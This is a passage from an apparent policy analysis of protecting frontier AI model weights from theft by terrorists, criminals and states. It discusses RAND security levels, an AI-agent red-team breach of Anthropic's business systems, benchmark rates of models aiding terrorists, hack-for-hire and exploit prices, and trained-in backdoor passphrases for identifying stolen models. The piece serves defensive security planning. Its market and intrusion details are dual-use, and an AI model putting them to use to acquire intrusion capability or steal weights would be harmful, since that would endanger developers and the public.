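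Hardened interfaces make that disagreement less important. Most staff who work with a model need to run or train it, but rarely need to read the raw file. Under SL3 they work through software that lets them do their jobs but makes copying the weights difficult. The software should be simple and use as little outside code as possible, to leave fewer places for flaws. It runs on a few central, closely watched systems, because a forgotten copy of the weights on another server would make the rest of the security useless.

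An insider programme looks for employees who might steal the weights or help someone else do it. Staff know that the company monitors their access to the weights, and they have a way to report suspicious behaviour. These measures also work against outsiders who take over an employee's account, because the system treats those outsiders as employees.

SL3 calls for two independent layers of security, so that a thief who breaks one still can't take the weights. If each layer fails against 5% of attempts and the failures are independent, both fail against 0.25%. The benefit mostly disappears if the layers share a weakness, such as the same administrator or supplier. SL4 calls for four layers and SL5 for eight.

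Other SL3 measures include searching the premises for unauthorised devices, planting decoy files that reveal an intruder, and having an elite outside team try to break in with full knowledge of the design. Suppliers must be about as secure as the developer. In 2024 RAND judged that companies could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year, and that frontier developers had not yet fully done so.

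### Do developers meet SL3?

Outsiders can judge how much protection is enough only from what companies disclose and from incidents. In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup founded by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers who look for flaws, and its agents got in through ordinary business software from other companies. Chowdhary writes that they reached pay and job-offer details, meeting transcripts, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

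Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached some sales, personnel and IT systems, but said that Cathedral had not accessed the weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Ifeng that draws on the *Washington Post*, gives a fuller account. Anthropic said that Cathedral had first spent several days trying to break Anthropic's own software and failed. It also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

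The companies disagree about how serious this was. In its draft report, Cathedral describes the findings as a wake-up call for American companies. Anthropic says that Cathedral exaggerated the national security implications, broke some of the programme's rules and did not disclose everything it had done. Both have an interest in how the public reacts, since Cathedral sells AI security tools and would benefit from alarm, while Anthropic would benefit if people stayed calm. Alex Stamos, security chief of the coding company Cognition, reviewed the report at the *Post*'s invitation and said that the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better.

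This suggests that Anthropic fell short of SL3 on suppliers, while the barrier between its business systems and its weights seems to have held. The stolen information could still have helped a real thief. Someone who knows who works on a model, what they earn and how they talk to each other can write a more convincing fake message or choose a better target for a bribe. But Cathedral is not a typical terrorist cell. 凤凰网 puts its funding at $160 million and says that one founder used to be the Pentagon's chief data officer.

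Authorities also arrested an OpenAI engineer in October. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the engineer was charged with secretly installing a recording device, which officials say was an attempt to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology. OpenAI found the device around September 30 in one of its San Francisco offices, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026).

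A recorder in a meeting room can't copy model weights, but it can pick up training methods or details of how the company protects its models. If the allegation is true, an employee took a serious legal risk to get company secrets. A developer that guards only against hackers on the internet would miss an insider like this.

### Whose insiders are cloud staff?

A dispute over Anthropic's 2025 policy shows that it can be hard to say who counts as an insider. The policy promised protection against corporate spies but not against sophisticated insiders, meaning people who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. Amazon, Google and Microsoft own data centres that run Anthropic's models. A critic argued online that an executive at one of these companies could order an espionage team to take the weights from the company's own machines, and that Anthropic was therefore breaking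 its promise.

An Anthropic employee replied that this scenario was outside the policy's scope because the policy excludes sophisticated insiders. The critic objected that most readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff, or at most its contractors. The critic estimated that the employee's reading covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, rather than the 50 to 100 the critic had expected.

If each person had a one in 10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year, the yearly risk of theft would be about 0.7% with 75 people and about 22% with 2,500. The wording of the exclusion could therefore greatly affect how much protection the policy promised.

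The employee then said the policy did cover staff at partner companies who could physically reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights, and had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them. The employee added that this was not their decision and that they did not know every detail of how Anthropic had checked its partners. They also said Anthropic would still treat a theft by someone the policy excluded as a security incident, and promised to argue for clearer wording.

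The employee mainly argued that the policy targeted individual terrorists and small groups, and that the critic's scenario added little to that risk. This is reasonable for theft by executives, because a cloud company that steals a model to improve its own products does serious wrong but doesn't give the model to terrorists. But a technician with the same physical access might sell a copy to anyone, so a developer concerned only with misuse still has to count cloud staff as potential thieves.

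### A rich group with its own scientists

Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example of a terrorist group that doesn't fit the argument for moderate protection. In 1995 members of this Japanese religious movement released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people. The movement had hundreds of millions of dollars in assets, recruited university-trained scientists and built its own sarin plant. It also tried and failed to make weapons from anthrax and botulinum toxin.

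Aum had already completed most of the steps CSIS describes. It had the money, buildings, equipment and willingness to kill, but its scientists could not solve their technical problems in biology. A strong model could plausibly have helped with those problems. CSIS notes that frontier models outperformed experts on some troubleshooting tasks in biology and chemistry in 2025.

Aum might also have been better at stealing weights than most terrorist groups. In 2000, Japanese police found that software companies tied to the movement had written programs for government agencies and large businesses. A group like that could try to infiltrate an AI developer through a supplier or have a loyal member apply for a job there. RAND lists both methods among the ways to steal weights.

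Aum's fortune was far larger than the budget RAND assumes for even an OC4 operation, but the group lacked a state's powers, so it would probably count as an unusually rich OC3 attacker. SL3 is aimed at such groups, and its rules for suppliers and staff address the routes Aum might have taken. But SL3 leaves little margin against a group with this much money and patience, which can try repeatedly and might hire better hackers or get a copy of the weights from a state.

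If 19 weak attackers each have a 0.05% chance of stealing the weights in a given year and one strong group has a 5% chance, the risk of a theft that year is about 5.9%, and most of that risk comes from the strong group.

Such groups are rare, however. If one attempts a theft every thirty years, that adds less than 0.2 percentage points to the average yearly risk of theft, compared with roughly 1% from weak attackers. But a group like Aum could do far more harm with a biology model than most weak attackers could, so it may account for most of the expected deaths.

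### Does theft matter if other models will help?

Terrorists may have no reason to steal a model if they can download one that is good enough, or get a commercial one to help. In the 2026 pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorists' use of the internet, tested how readily models help terrorists. It graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The testers used no jailbreaks and asked each question only once, even if the model refused.

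About a third of the responses gave real help with making a weapon or planning an attack, beyond what an ordinary web search would return. Models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases, they warned that the request was dangerous but answered it anyway. Models complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful aim, and with 42% when the same requests were presented as research.

Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about avoiding detection, planning with AI agents and running autonomous operations. A terrorist therefore has little need to steal weights to get help with everyday tasks like these last three.

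The sample also included two open-weight models whose safeguards third parties had removed, and these complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model answered the same number of questions, these two account for about 7 of the 43 percentage points that were not full refusals, so models with their normal safeguards gave most of the help.

The overall figures mainly describe open-weight models, and the pilot tested only 26 of the organisation's 152 listed kinds of misuse. The test also used single questions, but real users can keep asking, so determined people would probably get more help than these figures suggest. However, a model's willingness to help is different from its ability. A weak model with no safeguards will try to answer everything, but may still be unable to help a team of biologists with the step holding them back.

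Theft matters for misuse when the stolen model can do something dangerous that the models a group can already use cannot. Let W again be the stolen model's ability, T the level at which a model becomes dangerous, and A the most dangerous ability the same group can already get, either from an open-weight model without safeguards or by tricking a commercial service. Theft creates a new danger if W is at least T and A is below T. If A has already reached T, the group can do the harm without stealing anything, although a better model might still let it do so faster or more reliably.

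The Kimi K3 test showed that in July 2026 the best closed models got much further through a cyberattack than an open-weight model that anyone would soon be able to download. This gap may be different in biology, and it will close as open-weight models improve.

A developer can estimate the gap between its model and the best downloadable one by giving skilled testers the downloadable model, with its safeguards removed, and comparing what they achieve with what its own model allows. If the results are about the same, strong weight security does little to prevent misuse. If only the developer's model gets a small expert team past the obstacle, the developer should have at least SL3 in place before anyone outside knows the model exists. It should also plan for a group as rich and patient as Aum, which requires security above SL3 if the model has the most dangerous biological abilities.

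## Can non-state attackers hire or buy the intrusion skills of a state?

A terrorist group as rich as Aum Shinrikyo could hire former government hackers instead of training its own, and buy some of the tools governments use. It would have much more trouble buying the other advantages of an OC4 attacker, such as legal cover and access built up over years. A private client with enough money therefore seems to become an unusually strong OC3 attacker rather than a small intelligence service.

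Several kinds of business sell intrusion. Hack-for-hire groups break into accounts and give the client what they find. Spyware vendors sell a tool that the customer operates. Brokers trade exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws), including zero-days. Some criminals sell access to networks they have broken into, and some contractors hack for a state while also working for themselves.

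### Hackers who work for private clients

The best-documented hack-for-hire firms are Indian. Appin began in Delhi in 2003 as a computer security training company. According to Reporters Without Borders' *The Indian cyber-security giant silencing media outlets worldwide*, Reuters found that Appin became a hacking business that stole secrets from executives, politicians and military officials around the world. An Indian court ordered Reuters to take the story down, and it took ten months to get the order reversed. Lawyers for Appin's co-founder, Rajat Khare, call the accusations against him false. SecurityWeek reports that an analysis by the security company SentinelOne supports Reuters' findings. SentinelOne also found that Appin bought malware from freelancers and used private exploit services.

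Former Appin employees went on to found or join other firms, including BellTroX. *Dark Basin* (2020), a report by the Canadian research group Citizen Lab, found that BellTroX's hackers had targeted thousands of people and hundreds of institutions on six continents. Citizen Lab first suspected a state, but the targets were too varied for that, and they were often all on one side of a lawsuit or business deal. The hackers relied heavily on tricking people into giving up their passwords.

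Reporters have also learned what these services cost. For the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Inside the global hack-for-hire industry* (2022), two journalists invented a corporate investigation company in London, posed as former British spies and met hackers in India. One hacker, Tej Singh Rathore, said he charged $3,000 to $20,000 per email account. Another, Utkarsh Bhargava, charged $10,000 to $15,000 per job.

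The hackers' claims need some caution. Rathore first said he had hacked more than 500 accounts, then lowered the number to 100 and admitted to boasting. He also failed at some jobs, including an attempt to get into the email of a murdered Canadian billionaire.

A terrorist group might be able to hide its identity from hackers like these. Rathore often dealt only with private investigators and didn't know who the final client was, and he talked to the journalists when they approached him through an invented company. But a request for a frontier model's weights would stand out much more than a request for a spouse's email. The weights would also be worth far more than the hacker's fee, so the client would have to trust the hacker not to sell another copy.

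None of these cases involved a target as well protected as model weights should be. Bhargava's jobs included stealing passenger lists from EgyptAir, a task he described as very easy. Google's *Countering hack-for-hire groups* notes that such firms exploit known security flaws, which a careful developer would have fixed. RAND found a service that bypasses common forms of two-step login for $400 a month, but RAND's SL2 benchmark already includes hardware security keys, which resist such attacks. Ordinary hack-for-hire groups therefore mainly threaten developers that have not fully met SL2.

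Criminals who sell ready-made access pose a similar danger. They often charge no more than a few thousand dollars for a stolen login or a foothold in a company's network. But they can sell only the access they already have, so a client who wants access to a particular AI developer may find nothing for sale.

### Spyware and exploits

Spyware vendors have much better tools, but they are choosier about their customers. The Israeli company NSO Group makes Pegasus, which can take over a phone without the owner noticing. An NSO executive testified in an American court that between 2018 and 2020 the standard price for European governments was $7 million to hack 15 devices at a time, according to TimesLIVE's *Meta suit against Israel's NSO offers insight into world of cyberespionage* (2025). Hacking phones outside the customer's country cost another $1 million or $2 million.

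RAND points out that one NSO exploit let all the company's clients run malicious software on any iPhone in the world for years. A private company can therefore match a state in technical skill, at least against phones. NSO says it sells only to states, so a terrorist group would have to get a government to buy the service for it or obtain the software illegally.

Getting the software may not be enough to use it. Bhargava sent the undercover reporters what he said was Pegasus code, and a researcher at Amnesty International confirmed that it was a partly dismantled version. Bhargava would still have had to repackage it and build a system to receive the stolen data. NSO denied that its code had leaked.

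Attackers can get tools made by a state's suppliers more directly through exploit brokers. Peter Williams was general manager of Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the US government and its allies. Over three years he stole eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. His contracts with the broker also included regular payments for follow-on support.

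The broker therefore paid an average of at most $500,000 for each component. Williams admitted that his thefts cost his employer $35 million, so the broker paid a small fraction of what the employer lost. The broker, Operation Zero, says it resells exploits to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government, as Uren (2025) reports. The US Treasury alleges that it resold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user, according to Baker McKenzie's *US sanctions Russian zero day exploit broker for theft of trade secrets*. The original maker had lost control over who could buy the tools, although this is not evidence that a terrorist could become a customer.

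Ordinary criminals eventually got a set of hacking tools that was probably built for a government. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 iPhone exploits that Google first saw in February 2025, when a customer of a surveillance company was using it. That summer, suspected Russian spies used it against Ukrainians. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China were using it to steal cryptocurrency.

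The co-founder of the phone security company iVerify estimated that Coruna cost millions of dollars to develop (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*). Two former L3Harris employees told the news site TechCrunch that Trenchant had built at least part of it. Pixel Envy's *L3Harris, a U.S. Military Contractor, Likely Built 'Coruna' iPhone Hacking Toolkit* notes that nobody has established how the kit leaked, though Williams may seem the obvious source.

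Google thinks the kit's spread points to an active market in second-hand exploits. Such tools are less useful against a careful target. Coruna worked only on iPhone software released up to December 2023, and the criminals were using it about two years later, when anyone with an up-to-date phone was safe from it. But Google warns that several groups now have advanced techniques that they could combine with newly found flaws.

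### Contractors who hack for states

Some contractors hack for governments rather than selling them tools. I-Soon, a Shanghai company, became the best-known Chinese example in February 2024, when someone posted its internal files online. In March 2025, US prosecutors charged eight of its employees, alleging that I-Soon billed Chinese security agencies between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. I-Soon also sometimes hacked on its own initiative and looked for an agency to buy the data afterwards.

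A contractor that steals data before finding a buyer might also sell to a private client, though the allegations against I-Soon concern sales to the state. In the leaked files, I-Soon employees complained about low pay, so a rich group might also be able to hire them by offering more.

Bhargava made this kind of move in 2016, when he left his employer to set up a private business. He told the undercover reporters that the employer had hacked foreign ministries for the Indian government, with about three months for each target. His new clients got his training and experience without the Indian government's protection or whatever access its agencies already had.

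### What a budget buys

This table shows how much of each item a client could buy by spending RAND's entire maximum budget for OC3 ($1 million) or OC4 ($10 million) on it. The prices are at or near the top of the ranges that sellers, courts and researchers have reported, except for the $500,000 exploit price, which is RAND's example for a flaw in the Chrome browser.

| Purchase | Price of one | With $1 million | With $10 million |
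|---|---|---|---|
| Email account from an Indian hacker | $20,000 | 50 | 500 |
| Email inbox at I-Soon's top price | $75,000 | 13 | 133 |
| Exploit for a widely used browser | $500,000 | 2 | 20 |
| Zero-day at the top of RAND's 2024 range | $2.5 million | None | 4 |
| NSO's service for 15 phones | $7 million | None | 1, if a government is buying |

A rich client could clearly afford things that RAND doesn't expect of most OC3 attackers. But RAND warns that a state can reuse tools it already has, so the table makes clients and states look more alike than they are.

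RAND says defending against an attacker with 50 zero-days is very different from defending against one with two. Monitoring software and a few layers of defence can stop an attacker with only a few zero-days, but an attacker with many can get around them. At $500,000 each, 50 zero-days would cost $25 million, which is more than the OC4 budget.

If a state spends that $25 million and uses the collection in 100 operations, its exploits cost $250,000 per operation. A private client who wants to break into one AI developer would pay the full $25 million for the same collection. Real costs would be higher for both, because software makers fix flaws and attackers then have to replace the exploits that relied on them, but the state would still spread its costs over many more targets.

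Unlike private clients, states can also get exploits by passing laws instead of buying them. RAND cites a Chinese law that requires people who find security flaws to report them to the government, and expects the government to have most of the zero-days reported from China before anyone fixes them.

### What is hard to buy

A state's most valuable advantage in an operation may be the access it already has. RAND cites press reports that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 and planned to place millions of hidden implants in computers and networks. A state with a presence like this might already be inside one of an AI developer's suppliers when it decides to steal a model, while a private client would usually have to start from outside.

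Non-state attackers can buy only some of the legal cover that a state gives its hackers. Hackers in India told the undercover reporters that they had no fear of the police, and one laughed when asked whether any Indian hacker had been caught. Clients and middlemen in other countries are more exposed. Deibert's *Jail Time for Private Detective* reports that an American court sentenced Aviram Azari, an Israeli private detective involved in the BellTroX hacking, to 80 months in prison. The theft of a dangerous AI model would also attract far more police attention than the theft of a businessman's emails. Even hackers whom the police ignore lack a state's power to order a phone company to let them listen to calls.

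A state can reach a target through its suppliers by ordering a company on its own territory to cooperate. A private group would have to bribe someone at a supplier or own one itself. Aum's links to software companies suggest this is possible. Reaching a target this way takes patience as well as money. A state can pay staff to work on one target for years without results, while hired hackers want payment and may give up or exaggerate their progress.

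Human agents are the easiest of these advantages to buy. Williams, who had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, betrayed Trenchant for a few million dollars while he was running it, even though the company's work depended on secrecy. An AI company's employees might be harder to bribe if they are very well paid, but a rich group needs to bribe only one of them.

A rich client could have a team of professional hackers, an insider, and one or two zero-days. RAND treats the hackers and the insider as alternatives at OC3. In the earlier example of SL3's two security layers, only 0.25% of attempts got through both. If a bribed employee opens one layer, the hired hackers' chance of success rises 20-fold, to 5%.

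### Does a rich client reach OC4?

A rich client can reach OC4 on some measures. Ten million dollars would pay 100 people $100,000 each for a year, though it would leave nothing for tools. But it would be hard to recruit 100 hackers without attracting an informer or an undercover officer, and the group would still lack a state's legal powers. So a rich client is better described as a strong OC3 attacker, unless a government protects or helps it.

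A developer that has only just reached SL3 is still at risk, because a theft does not require all the missing advantages. A client with a cooperative employee at the developer may not need to tap any phones. To prevent misuse, a developer would probably gain more from SL4's four independent layers of defence and its tougher programme against insiders than from its protection against eavesdropping equipment.

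AI may let weaker groups do without hired hackers. Rathore sometimes spent weeks studying a target before approaching them, and language models can now do much of that research and write the messages. Google found comments in the criminals' additions to Coruna that looked as if a language model had written them. AI agents also can't inform on a client, which makes them attractive to groups that struggle to find trustworthy hackers. The Kimi K3 test suggests that a downloadable model can already do part of a skilled intruder's work, and better models could also make it cheaper to find zero-days. But AI can't give a group the legal protection or existing access that a government can.

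### Attempts to restrict the market

Governments have made the business riskier, with mixed results. The United States put NSO on a trade blacklist in 2021. NSO then defaulted on $500 million of debt, and creditors foreclosed on its parent company in 2023, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. In May 2025 a jury ordered NSO to pay $168 million for hacking WhatsApp users. A judge later reduced the damages to about $4 million but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again. Meta's lawyers said NSO had kept targeting it after the lawsuit began.

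Sanctions work best on companies that need Western customers, banks or technology. In February 2026 the United States sanctioned Operation Zero and its owner, the first sanctions under a law against the theft of American trade secrets. They freeze any property the company and its owner have in the United States and generally forbid Americans to deal with either. This may discourage people like Williams from selling, but a Russian broker that sells to the Russian government can probably stay in business.

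Smaller hack-for-hire firms are hard to suppress because they need little equipment and can re-form under new names. In 2015 American prosecutors charged BellTroX's director over an earlier hacking scheme, but in 2020 Citizen Lab found a large operation linked to the company. In September 2026 US lawmakers from both parties were asking the Commerce Department to sanction BellTroX and two other Indian firms, according to Citizen Lab's *Group of Bipartisan Lawmakers Ask US Government to Ban Several Hack-for-Hire Firms* (2026).

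The main international effort to limit the spread and misuse of commercial hacking tools is the Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France started in February 2024. Israel, where NSO is based, did not sign its opening declaration. In April 2025, participating governments agreed on a voluntary code of practice for how states should regulate and buy such tools. That same year, Coruna passed from a surveillance customer to suspected spies and then to criminals.

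## Could weights stolen by a state reach terrorists or criminals?

Weights stolen by a state could end up with criminals, as the Coruna kit did. The state might give them to a proxy, sell them or publish them. It might also lose control of them if an employee leaks a copy or someone else steals one. Governments have strong reasons not to share a dangerous model deliberately, so a leak or theft is more likely.

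Nobody knows how likely it is that weights stolen by a state would reach terrorists or criminals. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, let alone one in which a state stole weights and then lost them. The best evidence comes from nuclear technology, hacking tools, and two AI models that leaked after their developers shared them.

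### Why a state would keep the weights

A state that steals a model to catch up with a rival loses some of its advantage each time someone else gets a copy. Sharing the model could also hurt the state, since a proxy can change sides and an epidemic can spread back to the country that helped start it. Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, asks why a government would give a militant group nuclear weapons when it could control the group more easily by supplying limited conventional arms. A state with a stolen model can similarly run it itself and give a proxy only the answers needed for one operation. The proxy could still do great harm with those answers, but it would not have the weights.

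A state would be more tempted to sell the stolen weights. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee thinks other countries might pay more than $100 million for a frontier model, but doubts it is worth that much if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. Banerjee assumes that only countries racing to build advanced AI would buy. Even so, each sale adds another government that could lose the weights. If each holder has an independent 5% chance of losing them to a non-state group, the chance that at least one of four holders does so is about 19%.

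Banerjee thinks a state is unlikely to publish stolen weights, because it would harm its diplomatic relations if the world learned of the theft. A state without the computing power to exploit a model might still publish the weights anonymously to take away the developer's advantage.

Publication would be the worst outcome for misuse. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that if weights that can help build weapons of mass destruction became public, the threat may be far greater than if a rival superpower stole them. Anyone could download the weights, and the release could not be reversed. The paper therefore recommends security against well-resourced terrorists and ideological insiders, and calls superpower-proof security implausible. This position is close to the common view, but it makes sense for preventing misuse only if weights stolen by superpowers rarely reach anyone else.

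### Would the sponsor be caught?

Fear of retaliation is another reason to keep the weights. The political scientists Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, argue that a leader would use terrorists to deliver a nuclear bomb only if this kept the state's role secret. A leader who didn't care about retaliation could simply launch the bomb. They then argue that the secret would not last:

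1. Investigators usually identify the group behind a very deadly attack. They did so for 73% of attacks that killed more than 100 people, compared with 40% of those that killed at most four. For attacks that killed at least ten people in the United States or a major ally, the figure was 97%.
2. Investigators could then trace the group to its sponsor, because most terrorist groups have only one or two. Of the few countries that sponsor terrorism, only Pakistan has nuclear weapons or enough material to make one.
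3. The sponsor would therefore expect devastating retaliation, just as if it had attacked directly.

The Belfer Center policy brief *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, by the same scholars, adds that a state would trust only a group it knew well, which would make the connection easier to find. It also says investigators mostly solve such cases through phone intercepts, informants and ordinary police work rather than by analysing the bomb's material.

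Critics mostly accept this argument but think it is too narrow. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) calls deliberate transfer far-fetched and says terrorists are much more likely to steal material from a poorly guarded stockpile. Leah finds the argument convincing but notes that it assumes the material comes from a state rather than a renegade individual.

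Both criticisms apply to stolen weights, and the argument's second step is also weaker for AI. A group that used a model to make a pathogen might have stolen the model from its developer, downloaded an open-weight one or tricked a commercial service. Investigators could not tell from the pathogen which model the group had used. If they had a 97% chance of identifying the group, and then a 20% chance of proving which state supplied the weights, the sponsor's chance of exposure would be about 19%. That might still deter most governments, since they would be risking a war, but it is far below near-certainty.

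A state that gets caught may also escape serious punishment if other countries need its help. After the Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad, the US government largely accepted Pakistan's refusal to let American intelligence officers question him. The US government also asked Congress for about $698 million in aid to Pakistan for 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service. This case is weak evidence about what would happen after a mass-casualty attack, because nobody had used Khan's technology in one.

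### Can a developer recognise its own model?

A developer could prove that a model is its own by training in a secret response. Banerjee suggests a passphrase that triggers unusual behaviour nobody would otherwise see. If a suspicious new service appeared online, the developer could try the phrase on it. If someone published the weights, the developer could also compare them with its own.

This makes it riskier for a state to publish the weights or sell access to the model openly. It does much less to stop a private handover, because the developer can't try the phrase on a copy running on a terrorist group's own computers. A match identifies the model but doesn't reveal who stole it or passed it on. Developers can narrow down the source by marking each customer's copy differently, but a thief who takes the original avoids those marks. A thief might also remove a mark by fine-tuning the model,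 though they couldn't easily be sure they had found every one.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that companies use that uncertainty by announcing, truthfully or not, that their weights contain hidden backdoors that make a thief vulnerable. This might lower the price of a stolen model, since the buyer would have to trust both the thief and the thief's engineers. It would probably do little to discourage someone who wants to leak the weights for ideological reasons.

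### The Khan network

A. Q. Khan's career shows how technology stolen for a state can spread further. *The A. Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007) describes how he worked in the 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. Khan was not cleared to visit the enrichment plant but went there repeatedly, and he spent 16 days unsupervised with secret centrifuge documents. At the end of 1975 he left for Pakistan, apparently with designs and a list of about a hundred suppliers.

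Pakistan used the technology to make material for its own bomb, but the technology also spread to other countries. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), a report on Libya by the UN's nuclear inspectors, records that Khan offered to sell Libya centrifuge technology in January 1984, about eight years after leaving the Netherlands. Libya declined at first but later became a customer. Khan also confessed to supplying Iran and North Korea, though North Korea denies it.

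Pakistan's government maintains that Khan acted alone and for personal gain. Breivik and Toft report that most experts doubt this, because deals on that scale would have needed logistical help from the military, civilian authorities or both. As head of Pakistan's enrichment laboratory, Khan had access to cargo planes and could ship goods without customs inspection. A former army chief, Mirza Aslam Beg, admitted that Khan had told him about a transfer of used centrifuges to Iran. Pakistan pardoned Khan within a day of his confession and prosecuted none of the roughly twenty associates it questioned.

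The case is hard to classify as either a state selling a secret or an insider leaking it, because some officials may have approved or tolerated sales that others knew nothing about. Lieber and Press reason about what a leader would decide, but a leader who fears retaliation can prevent a transfer only by controlling the people who hold the secret. The Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* (2011) mentions fears that radical sympathisers inside the nuclear programme could pass on its secrets, or that radicals could take over the government.

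Khan's associates also had files that were as easy to copy as weights. In 2004 Swiss investigators seized computers from the Tinners, engineers who had worked with Khan. *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright, 2008) reports that the computers held encrypted designs for warheads smaller and more advanced than the one Khan had sold to Libya. Albright writes that Pakistani officials were "genuinely shocked" to learn that their own designs had probably leaked. The Swiss government destroyed the files it held, but a senior IAEA official doubted that the Tinners were the only people with copies.

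Khan's network is an imperfect comparison for AI. His known customers were governments, not terrorists, and even they found his goods hard to use. Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges of an advanced type but never received a complete machine from that order, and the IAEA concluded that Libya could not make weapon components. Khan's customers also needed heavy equipment, which spies could find. The network collapsed after investigators searched a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya in October 2003. A group that receives model weights needs no such shipments, so onward transfer could be more useful to terrorists and harder to detect.

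However, stolen weights may lose their value faster than stolen centrifuge designs. Centrifuge designs from the 1970s were still valuable decades later, whereas a model as capable as a frontier model may be available to download within a year. If Khan had stolen weights instead and taken eight years to offer them to Libya, they would probably have been worthless by then.

### The NSA's hacking tools

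Thieves can also steal from an intelligence service. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers tried to auction hacking tools that it said came from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The group did not get the price it wanted, according to the security company mnemonic's *Threat Advisory* (2017), and released a large collection of the tools for free in April 2017. Nobody has publicly established who the group was.

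Other attackers adopted the tools within weeks. Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017) reports that one of the tools had infected more than 400,000 computers in about 150 countries before the WannaCry attack in May. WannaCry spread by itself from computer to computer, locking files and demanding payment. Both WannaCry and NotPetya, a destructive attack in June, used a leaked exploit called EternalBlue. De Tomas Colatin's *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)* notes that someone also adapted another leaked exploit to work on newer versions of Cisco's software.

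The NSA is one of the world's most capable intelligence agencies and had strong reasons to keep these tools secret. A state that can steal an AI developer's model weights may therefore still fail to protect them. The failed auction also suggests that thieves who can't find a buyer may give away what they stole.

However, the United States later blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya, so the most famous attacks with the leaked tools are not clear examples of criminals gaining a state's weapons. The NSA had also spread its tools across many operations, whereas a state could keep stolen weights in one guarded building. Frontier model weights are harder to smuggle out than a collection of exploits because the files are so large.

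A leak of model weights would be worse than the leak of EternalBlue because it would be harder to remedy. Microsoft had fixed the flaw behind EternalBlue a month before the exploit leaked, so people who had updated their computers were safe from it. A developer can't make a stolen model harmless with an update. Defenders would have to protect everything the model could help attack, which is feasible for some software but much harder for human bodies.

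### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

The two best-known leaks of AI models began with people who had permission to use them. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within days someone had put the full model on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley complained in a letter (U.S. Senate, 2023) that the model was available to anyone, without monitoring or oversight.

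In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model by Mistral on the website Hugging Face. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked it. The customer's copy was compressed and had a watermark, which may have helped Mistral identify the source. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, did not demand that the poster take the model down, and suggested only that they "might consider attribution". Users replying to him in Hugging Face's *Might consider attribution* pointed out that people had already converted the model into another format several times.

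Both leaks spread quickly, and one happened despite the watermark. But they are weak evidence of how often a well-guarded model would leak, because an intelligence service would be far stricter than either company was. Nevo explains in the interview by Rodriguez and Harris that Meta gave LLaMA to almost anyone who asked and planned to publish it anyway, and that Mistral had also been fairly relaxed about its model.

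But a state that stole a model to catch up would want its companies, laboratories and army to use it. If 20 people could copy the weights, and each had a one in 5,000 chance of leaking them in a given year, the risk of a leak that year would be about 0.4%. With 200 people, it would be about 4%. The state could reduce this risk by letting most people use the model without giving them the weights, as RAND recommends for developers, but it would then have to build and maintain the same kind of security that its spies got past.

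### How much would onward transfer add to the risk?

Let s be the chance that a state steals the weights in a given year, and q the chance that such a theft leads to a non-state actor getting a copy while the model is still unusually dangerous. The yearly risk from this route is s × q.

If s is 20% and q is 5%, for example, non-state actors have a 1% chance a year of getting the weights through a state. If they also have a 1% chance a year of stealing the weights directly, the total is about 2%. No one has measured these probabilities, and the true ones could be much higher or lower.

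Improving defences against criminals reduces only part of this risk. If a developer cuts the chance of direct theft from 1% to 0.1% a year, the total falls to about 1.1%, and roughly nine-tenths of that comes through states. Even if it stopped all direct theft, the developer would have to make theft by states less likely to get the total below 0.5%.

Security might not need to stop the best intelligence services. Suppose the 20% yearly chance of state theft consists of a 10% chance of theft by ordinary state agencies, which leak stolen weights 8% of the time, and a 10% chance of theft by the top services, which leak them 2% of the time. The ordinary agencies then contribute 0.8 percentage points of the yearly leak risk, and the top services 0.2. SL4, which is meant to stop most standard state operations, could remove most of that risk without SL5. The Shadow Brokers case is a reason to doubt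 that top services are four times as careful.

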